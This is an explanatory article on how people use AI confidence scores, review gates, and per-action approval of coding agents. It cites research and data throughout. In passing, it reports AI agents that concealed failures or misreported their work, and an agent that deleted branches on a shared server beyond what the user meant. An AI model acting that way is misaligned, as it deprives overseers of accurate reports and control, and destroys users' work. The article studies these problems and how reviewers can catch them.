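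People who follow a system only when it is confident can be less accurate than if they always followed it. Suppose a system is right on 95% of 50 easy cases and 60% of 50 hard ones, and displays those percentages as its confidence. A user who is right on 80% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones follows the system on the easy cases and her own judgment on the hard ones. She gets 72.5 cases right on average, but would get 77.5 right by always following the system. She is correct that the system is less reliable on hard cases, but she is even less reliable on them. If she were right on 75% of the hard cases, perhaps because she had examined the patients and the system had only their photographs, she would get 85 right with the same approach.

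Zhang and colleagues tried giving some workers information that the model lacked. They left marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, out of one version of the model and told the workers it was missing. This made little difference to how often workers used the model's predictions and did not make the confidence scores more useful. But leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary test cases only from 84% to 83%, so the workers had little to add. Each combination of conditions also had only nine workers, too few to rule out a modest improvement.

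### Learning to correct a miscalibrated system

So far, users have had to take the signal mostly at face value. With experience, they might learn that a system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and correct for it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people.

In each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second. The screen then showed the AI's judgment about which colour had more dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant decided whether the AI was correct and found out immediately whether that decision was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

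The researchers assigned each participant to one of four systems. All four were correct half the time, so a participant who always accepted or always rejected the answer would score about 50%. With the standard system, confidence was usually above 50% for right answers and below 50% for wrong ones. The overconfident system showed higher confidence throughout, so the best cut-off for accepting an answer was 75%, while the underconfident system showed lower confidence and had a best cut-off of 25%. The fourth system reversed the scale, so high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong.

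| System | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Among the first three groups, users of the overconfident system had the most to unlearn. They caught only 38% of wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they caught 81% and still accepted 92% of right answers. They therefore improved by telling right answers from wrong ones rather than by distrusting the system in general.

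Users of the reversed system did much worse. Their accuracy was below chance in the first ten trials because they trusted the high scores. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. That described 44% of this group, compared with fewer than 15% of each other group.

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people translate the displayed confidence, c, into a perceived chance that the AI is right, v. The translation is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

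log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

The intercept b is baseline trust. A higher b means the person trusts the AI more at every confidence score. The slope w is sensitivity to confidence. If w is 0, the person ignores the score, and if w is negative, she trusts low scores more than high ones. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value.

On average, participants started with a baseline (b) of about 0.60 and a sensitivity (w) of about 0.69. They treated a displayed 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and a displayed 60% as 71%. By the end, users of the overconfident system had a baseline of −1.9 and a sensitivity of about 2.8, so they treated a displayed 60% as 32% and a displayed 80% as 88%.

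Both numbers change after each trial. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and the updates are:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (g − v)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates can differ between baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to the confidence scores (w), and between trials when the AI was right and trials when it was wrong. Suppose an average newcomer sees the overconfident system give a wrong answer at 90% confidence. She had put its chance of being right at 89%, so her prediction error is −0.89. With that group's average learning rates for wrong answers, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, her baseline trust falls from 0.60 to about 0.19, but her sensitivity falls only from 0.69 to 0.59. A confident mistake mainly lowers her overall trust in the system. Her sensitivity to the scores increases mostly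 on trials when the system is right, for which the learning rate for w is 0.55.

The model predicted 75% of individual decisions. With the reversed system, learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, while non-learners ended near zero. So the non-learners had stopped trusting high scores but had not begun to distrust them. After wrong answers, the learning rate for sensitivity was about 30 times higher in learners than in non-learners. Because the researchers had already sorted people by how well they learned, this result describes how the groups differed but does not explain why.

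The experiment suggests that people can correct for a system that is consistently too confident, but the conditions for learning were unusually good. Participants learned the truth within seconds of every answer. A dermatologist may wait a week for a biopsy result, and somebody who asks a chatbot about a historical date may never find out that the answer was wrong. Participants also saw about 25 errors in 50 trials because the system was right half the time, whereas a system that is right 95% of the time would make two or three errors in as many trials.

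The scores were also unusually informative. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the scores alone, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models' confidence typically has an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. If Li and Steyvers had used signals that weak, with the same bell-shaped distributions, an ideal observer would have judged only about 64% to 77% of the answers correctly. Participants would also have found the pattern much harder to spot, since many confident answers would have been wrong and many doubtful ones right.

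Even the standard system was not calibrated in the usual sense. The distributions imply that nearly all its answers at 70% confidence were right. Participants could do well by finding a cut-off, without learning what each percentage meant. A cut-off is enough for deciding whether to accept an answer, but not for deciding whether a 70% chance of cancer justifies an operation.

A learned correction can also mislead users when the system changes. If a vendor replaced the overconfident system with a well-calibrated one, experienced users would at first read an accurate 60% as 32%. Marusich and colleagues report that people adjust their trust less and less as they gain experience with a system whose reliability stays constant. The most experienced users could therefore be slow to notice the improvement.

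### Confidence that is wrong on purpose

If people consistently misread accurate confidence, a designer could distort the numbers to compensate. Vodrahalli and colleagues tried this with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising US cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. The researchers told participants that it was right about 80% of the time, which was true, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

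They first trained a model to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice, and by how much. They then looked for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The recommended answer always stayed the same, and only its confidence changed:

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, advice with 55% confidence would appear as 77%, and advice with 80% confidence as 92%. The search produced a large β, so even very tentative advice looked fairly confident.

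New participants generally did better when the advice came with exaggerated confidence than with the original confidence. In the British part of the study, their final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The overall improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the British and American results.

The advice was usually more accurate than people working alone. For paintings, it was right 90% of the time, while they were right 64% of the time. When the advice's confidence was exaggerated, people accepted more of this good advice, and the gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. The exaggeration did not help them recognise bad advice. The researchers' behavioural model predicted that people would be most likely to change their answers when the advice was confident and wrong. As in the earlier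 arithmetic, average accuracy can rise while people stop fewer of the system's errors.

The benefit may also fade with use. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the confidence was inflated. Li and Steyvers' participants, who did get feedback, learned to discount an overconfident system within 50 trials.

A later experiment found a benefit from the opposite distortion, underconfidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous. After 100 cases with feedback, they practised with a neural network that was right 94% of the time, seeing its prediction after making their own. Then they judged 120 more cells without the network. During practice, one group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A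 second group saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted label.

Only the first group became better calibrated in their own judgments. Their squared-error measure of miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' scores hardly changed. Novices tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, and seeing the cautious display seems to have made them less certain. They did not become better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. They may have learned to be less certain about every cell instead of learning which cells were difficult.

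Vodrahalli and colleagues wanted to improve decisions made while the AI's advice was on the screen, and found that exaggerated confidence helped. Understated confidence helped in the blood-cell experiment, which tested people's own judgment once the AI was gone. No single distortion would suit both purposes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* did not test whether novices became better at deciding when to rely on the network.

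Another objection is that the method is dishonest. A displayed 77% means that the system is right about three times in four on such cases. If it is actually right 55% of the time, the display is false, and a user who takes it literally may agree to an operation she would otherwise refuse. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead users and don't recommend the method for practical use.

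They do suggest that the altered number could work as a nudge. If a user responds to "70%" as though it meant 60%, showing her a higher number might bring her belief closer to the truth. But this works only if the designer knows how that user reads percentages. Their adjustment was the same for everyone, so it would mislead a user who reads percentages correctly. It also accustoms users to numbers adjusted to influence them, which would be dangerous if the person adjusting the numbers wanted to deceive them.

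### Confidence that fits what the user already believes

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, identify a problem that arises even when the system's confidence is accurate and the user is rational. A user with her own knowledge has to combine her confidence with the system's. The paper assumes that if a rational user would act at one pair of confidence levels, she would also act if both were higher. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when she and the system are each 70% sure would also treat when they are each 80% sure.

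This can lead to bad decisions, even though it sounds hard to dispute. In an invented group of 200 patients with suspicious moles, the system gives half of them a 40% chance of cancer and the other half 60%. Before seeing the score, the doctor notes whether she is worried.

| System's score | Doctor's view | Patients | With cancer | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Not worried | 60 | 18 | 30% |
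| 40% | Worried | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 60% | Not worried | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | Worried | 80 | 44 | 55% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients with a 40% score have cancer, as do 60 of the 100 with a 60% score. The doctor's judgment is informative too, since 55% of the patients who worry her have cancer, compared with about 43% of those who don't. But among patients with a 60% score, those who worry her are less likely to have cancer than those who don't. This could happen if the system and the doctor both react to the same harmless irregularity. A high score for a mole that doesn't worry her may mean the system has detected something she can't see.

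Suppose an operation is worthwhile only if the chance of cancer is above 70%. The best policy is to operate on the 20 patients who have a score of 60% and whom the doctor isn't worried about. But a rational doctor who operates on them would also operate on the 80 patients with the same score whom she is worried about, even though they have only a 55% chance of cancer. So no policy that treats more confidence as a stronger reason to operate can select the right patients.

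Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system's confidence aligned with the user's if such reversals are absent or small. Let s be the system's confidence that the patient has cancer and h the doctor's. For any two pairs with s ≤ s′ and h ≤ h′, alignment requires

P(cancer | s, h) − P(cancer | s′, h′) ≤ ε

for nearly all cases, where ε is a small tolerance. With perfect alignment, ε is zero, and the chance of cancer never falls when both confidence levels stay the same or rise. In the example, the largest reversal is 80% − 55%, or 25 percentage points. They prove that under perfect alignment, some rational policy of this kind is the best possible. If ε is above zero, the loss from using the best such policy is at most proportional to ε.

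The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the system separately for each level of the user's own confidence. When the doctor is not worried, the system would show 30% in place of 40% and 80% in place of 60%. When she is worried, it would show 55% in place of either score. She could then operate whenever the score was above 70%, which would select exactly the right 20 patients. The displayed scores would still be accurate. For example, 55% of the patients with a displayed score of 55% have cancer. Multicalibration therefore avoids the objection that exaggerated confidence is dishonest.

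The first evidence from real users came from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The city-recognition task had only one reversal, the fewest of the four, and was the only task on which people with advice did better than the advice alone, as measured by AUROC. This result is suggestive rather than conclusive because the four tasks could differ in many ways besides alignment.

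Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) describe a controlled experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. For each AI confidence level, the game used one pile with more red cards than that level implied and one with fewer, so the AI's confidence was accurate on average.

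In the badly aligned group, the game tended to show participants too many black cards from the redder pile and too many red cards from the other. At any given level of AI confidence, seeing more red cards was therefore a reason to guess black. Two better-aligned groups saw cards that did not mislead them in this way. When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in these two groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly aligned group.

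Part of that difference may come from the cards, because the groups did not see the same evidence. A fourth group gives a cleaner test of the remedy because it saw the same proportions of red and black cards as the badly aligned group. Its AI confidence values were adjusted by multicalibration, using data from 302 other participants. The largest reversal was 12 percentage points, compared with 20 in the badly aligned group. Participants' final guess was the best one only about 2 percentage points more often, and the evidence for this improvement was strong only when their first guess had also been the best one.

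Multicalibration might help more if it removed more of the reversals, but that would take more data. A hospital would need enough checked cases for every combination of the doctor's confidence level and the system's. The software would also have to require the doctor to record her own judgment before seeing the score.

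## Review gates and the conditions for real review

A user can ignore even an accurate confidence signal, but not a review gate, such as hospital software that won't book an operation until a dermatologist signs. A "low confidence" banner is only a warning, because the booking goes through whether or not she reads it. A button that opens a second photograph is an optional check, which she can skip. An audit of last month's operations is monitoring after the fact, which may improve later decisions but cannot undo an operation.

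A gate guarantees an opportunity to review, but the person may not use it. In the literature-review tool that Islam and colleagues built, a language model produces a draft at each stage, such as a search query or a summary, and the work continues only after a researcher acts on it. They warn that a researcher who clicks "accept" without checking makes the work look supervised when it isn't.

### What a reviewer needs

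The reviewer must be able to refuse approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that the person who approves an output not benefit from its approval, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) asks government agencies to make sure that officials can in practice use their right to override a system. A dermatologist who has to justify every refusal to her manager, but never an approval, has a formal right to override that she will find hard to use.

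The reviewer also needs time. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do 96 in an eight-hour day. If the system sends her 400 cases, she has 72 seconds for each. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, gives a military example. Targeting software can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, so the person with the final say has little chance to decide.

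A reviewer needs a source of information other than the output she is checking, as a dermatologist has when she can examine the mole itself. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary can tell whether it makes sense but not whether it is true. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents concealed failures or gave misleading accounts of their own work, and they suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

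Finally, she needs skill at finding the kind of error in question. An experienced programmer may overlook a mistake in an unfamiliar programming language, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Skill can also fade. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over when it fails. According to the column in The Straits Times, the aviation industry addresses this partly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand now and then.

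A gate can fail at any of these points, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose the dermatologist has time to look properly at 80% of the wrong outputs. In 70% of those cases she has the information that would expose the error, in 80% of those she recognises it, and in 90% of those her refusal stands. She therefore catches about 40% of the wrong outputs (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), even though each step succeeds at least 70% of the time.

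### When a gate pays

Reviewing everything is often a waste of money, and the catch rate largely determines when. Let p be the chance that an output is right, L the loss if an error gets through, d the catch rate and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With one, errors get through only a share 1 − d of the time, so the expected loss is (1 − p)(1 − d)L, plus the cost c. The review is worth having if the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

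(1 − p)dL > c

A review is worth its cost when p < 1 − c/(dL), where p is the probability that the output is right, c is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and L is the loss from an error. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $20. If reviewers catch half the errors, the cut-off is 0.96, so outputs that are less than 96% likely to be right are worth reviewing. If reviewers catch one error in ten, the cut-off drops to 0.80. An output with a 90% chance of being right then isn't worth reviewing, because the $20 review prevents only $10 of expected loss. If they catch fewer than one in fifty, no review is worth its cost.

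Reviewers also reject correct outputs. Let r be the share of correct outputs they reject and K the cost of each such rejection, such as the delay to an operation that a patient needed. The condition becomes

(1 − p)dL − prK > c

and the cut-off is (dL − c)/(dL + rK). The last column below assumes that reviewers reject 5% of correct outputs, at a cost of $200 each.

| Catch rate | Cut-off, ignoring wrong rejections | Cut-off, counting them |
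|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| 50% | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.727 |

The rule depends on an accurate value of p. If a system reports 97% confidence on outputs that are right 85% of the time, a clinic whose reviewers catch half of the errors will skip reviews that cost $20 each and would each have prevented $75 of expected loss. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far more overconfident than that.

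Review can cost much more than running the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that for a bank's AI customer-service agent, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of variable running costs and tokens 20% to 25%, excluding fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. When banks use agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the runs. If both estimates held for the same agent, one review would cost about 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for one run.

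These are a consultancy's own figures, and they don't measure how many errors the reviewers catch. McKinsey advises companies to simplify review, which saves money only if the catch rate holds up. Suppose a shorter form halves the cost of a review from $20 to $10, but the catch rate falls from 50% to 20%. For an output with a 90% chance of being right, the net benefit of a review falls from $30 to $10, even though the budget shows a saving.

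### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The catch rate also depends on how often errors occur. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and report whether it is there. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The founding study is Wolfe and colleagues' 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone can raise the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and fewer than 1% of the images they examine at work contain a target.

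Because reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the catch rate in the formula falls as a system improves. With the same $1,000 loss and $20 review, an output with a 97% chance of being right is worth reviewing at a 90% catch rate, since the review prevents $27 of expected loss. If the rarity of errors has lowered the catch rate to 65%, the review prevents only $19.50, which is less than it costs.

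In a review gate, the target is an error, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, a false alarm was instead an accepted error. When targets are rare, people mostly keep their ability to tell them from other things, but their response bias shifts and they demand more evidence before calling something a target. A leading theory is that they also stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays.

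When errors are rare, feedback can make reviewers more likely to miss them. A reviewer who learns the truth after every case is repeatedly told that she was right to find nothing, so she mainly learns that errors are rare and becomes more reluctant to report anything. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells in which this effect appeared only when people received feedback. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, feedback taught people to correct for an overconfident system, but errors were common there, with half the answers wrong.

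Even an attentive reviewer has trouble with very rare errors. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, and she catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, she catches 80 of the 100 errors but also flags 1,998 correct outputs. Only about 4% of her 2,078 flags are real errors, and whoever handles her flags will probably start to doubt them. If each review costs $20 and each wrong rejection $200, the gate saves money only if each uncaught error would cost about $30,000 or more.

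A good confidence signal can make the reviewer's job more manageable. Suppose half the errors fall among the 5% of outputs with the lowest confidence, and she reviews only those. She sees 5,000 outputs containing 50 errors and catches 40 of them, and about 29% of the outputs she flags are actual errors. The other 50 errors pass without review, which is one reason to also check some confident outputs at random. Sorting can also change how reviewers judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unknowingly shift their threshold when an AI system sends them a list with more cancers than usual.

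Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had little success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that left it in place, including filming people as they search, showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at, and making them wait before they answer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy, bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, also produced more false alarms.

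Becker and colleagues tested a version of that remedy that would suit a working gate. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar-looking Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one part of the experiment, half the students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the others, all containing a T and followed by feedback. The other half saw a burst of 50 extra displays, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

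The extra displays work like seeded errors, which are known errors that an organisation places among ordinary cases to measure how many a reviewer catches. Airports similarly project fictitious guns or explosives into images of travellers' bags. In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that the students looked towards shapes resembling the letter they had seen most, but did not inspect more of the display. A bank that seeds only misspelled names may therefore make its reviewers better at finding misspelled names but not forged payslips.

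The size of the effect may well differ for work such as reading an AI system's report on a loan application, which takes much longer than the couple of seconds needed to find a letter.

### Experts and wrong advice

Reviewers at a gate also see the system's answer before they decide, which can pull their judgment towards it even when errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammogram study as the clearest experimental estimate of this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

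| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and right suggestions help, so the harm compared with working alone is probably smaller than the drop between the columns. Also, not every wrong rating affects the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, treats ratings as equivalent if they lead to the same kind of management.

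This susceptibility extends beyond mammograms. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

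In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. They gave a fairly even mix of reasons for changing their ratings. Sometimes the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the reason was usually trust in the AI. If a review gate records a doctor's confidence along with her approval, that confidence may therefore just repeat the system's.

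### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared wrong advice with no advice, using seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

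In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved the problems in a laboratory, and two thirds of them could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions determined the chatbot's answers, so it matters little that it ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. It gave the right answer on about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident explanation on the rest.

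People with a chatbot consulted it on a little over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including problems on which they didn't consult it. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without a chatbot, and did not fall noticeably when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

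Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole. They also propose that AI has become a third system of human thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that this third system influences today's decisions at least as much as the other two.

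The experiments support a more modest conclusion. The 79.8% figure covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, many of whom may have been stuck, and its wrong answer was one that many people reach unaided. Random assignment gives a cleaner estimate, with access to a wrong answer lowering accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That is a serious loss, but the data would look the same whether people thought hard, got nowhere and took the chatbot's word, or never thought at all.

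The second experiment added a time limit of 30 seconds per problem, which lowered people's accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% of the time without it. There was no reliable sign that time pressure made them less selective about the chatbot's advice.

The third experiment is the most useful for designing a gate. About half of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% versus 87.6%). Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the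 others, so they were better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious.

Their accuracy on problems with a wrong chatbot answer rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. But incentives and feedback also improved people's unaided work, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Wrong advice therefore still left them about 19 points below what they could do alone, at least as large a gap as without the incentives. (Each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, so the unaided figures are less precise.)

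Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so their separate effects are unknown. An employer can pay for accuracy, but instant feedback is harder to provide. Seeded errors could provide some of it, because the employer already knows the correct answer in those cases.

### Making people think before they approve

Another approach is to change the order of events at the gate. Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make a person think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, reports an experiment on three such designs. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time offered suggestions with explanations.

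Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, and some of these also saw a message about the system's confidence when it was unsure. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Another group worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two of the designs. The results for picking the right ingredient were as follows.

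| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing, which makes people think about the AI's suggestions, raised the share of wrong suggestions they rejected from 36% to 52%. About half of those who rejected a wrong suggestion with forcing then chose another wrong ingredient, so rejecting an error and correcting it are separate skills. Even with forcing, people did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. No forcing design clearly beat the others, and showing the system's confidence made no significant difference.

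Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that cognitive forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on questions where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the gain where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues' pooled data suggest the same drawback, since people who had already given an answer usually failed to adopt the AI's correct one. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on L and K. Cognitive forcing makes sense before surgery, where accepting an error does far more harm than questioning a correct output, but it would be a nuisance in a spelling checker.

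Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. People tended to handle wrong suggestions best when using the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through.

The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing improved both groups' choice of the ingredient to remove. Only people with a high need for cognition made significantly more fully correct decisions, which also required the right substitute. Their rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. Yet the group that benefited more clearly was also the only one to report significantly lower trust in the forcing designs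 and less desire to use them. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups, though a significant gain in only one group doesn't show that the gains differ.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, propose that a person approving an AI agent's actions record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the screen would also show questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or "what evidence would change your mind?" They also suggest offering several options instead of one to accept or reject, and having people regularly do the underlying task without AI.

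The meal experiment gives some support to recording a view first. It is less certain that the questions help, because Mitchell and colleagues did not test them in a trial. A question about assumptions could help by pointing the reviewer to something she can check. If the dermatologist writes "the photograph is typical of those the classifier was trained on", she has a reason to look at the reliability score, which in her case is 11 out of 100. If she has to write a sentence like that 60 times a day, she will probably start pasting in the same one. The questions therefore suit a gate used for a few important decisions better than one that interrupts every step.

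They consider the objection that users will adapt to AI agents, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks her to authorise its actions, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt while the agents keep changing. Li and Steyvers' participants adapted quickly, but to a system that stayed the same.

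Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary but doubt that they are enough to solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong or persuade people too easily. In the meal experiment, every suggestion came with an explanation, and people who saw it immediately still followed 64% of the wrong suggestions. According to a Stanford analysis cited by Spatola, explanations reduce overreliance when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check. A link to the exact line in a contract meets the first condition, unlike ten pages of the model's reasoning.

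Weak review can also affect later versions of the system. Developers often use people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and may train on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over careful ones, and the next version's errors will be harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how developers train models, but did not measure it in a deployed product. They suggest auditing approvals against independent measures of review quality before treating them as a sign of success.

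They also favour measures that do not depend on how alert the reviewer is when approving, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and seeded errors. A hospital could send a reviewer on a break after she misses two seeded errors in a row. That would help if she missed them because she was tired, but not if the photograph didn't show what she needed to see.

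## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

A dermatologist may go through one review gate per patient, but a developer who works with a coding agent can face dozens or hundreds a day. The agent's language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Before carrying out an action, the software may stop and ask the developer, who can allow it once, refuse it, or allow all actions of that type from then on.

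Approving a whole class of commands removes the review of later ones. Suppose the agent asks to run a short Python program that counts the lines in a file, and the developer tells the software not to ask about Python again. Python programs can also delete folders and upload passwords, so the agent can now do almost anything without asking. Broad permissions are common among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

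### Actions, plans and finished work

A developer can also approve a plan before the agent starts or review the finished work, and each kind of approval exposes different mistakes.

| What she approves | What she can stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | A wrong goal or a bad approach, before any work starts | The agent departs from the plan, or a step has effects that the plan doesn't mention |
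| A single action | A harmful command, before it runs | The command looks harmless but isn't |
| The finished work | Faults in the result | Damage along the way, such as a deleted file or a leaked password |

For example, a user at Anthropic once asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent searched the shared server for branches with matching names and issued a command to delete them. If the agent had shown her a plan first, the user could have explained that she meant only the branches on her own computer. A permission prompt would have shown her the delete command. A review of the finished code would have shown nothing wrong, because deleting a branch does not change the remaining code.

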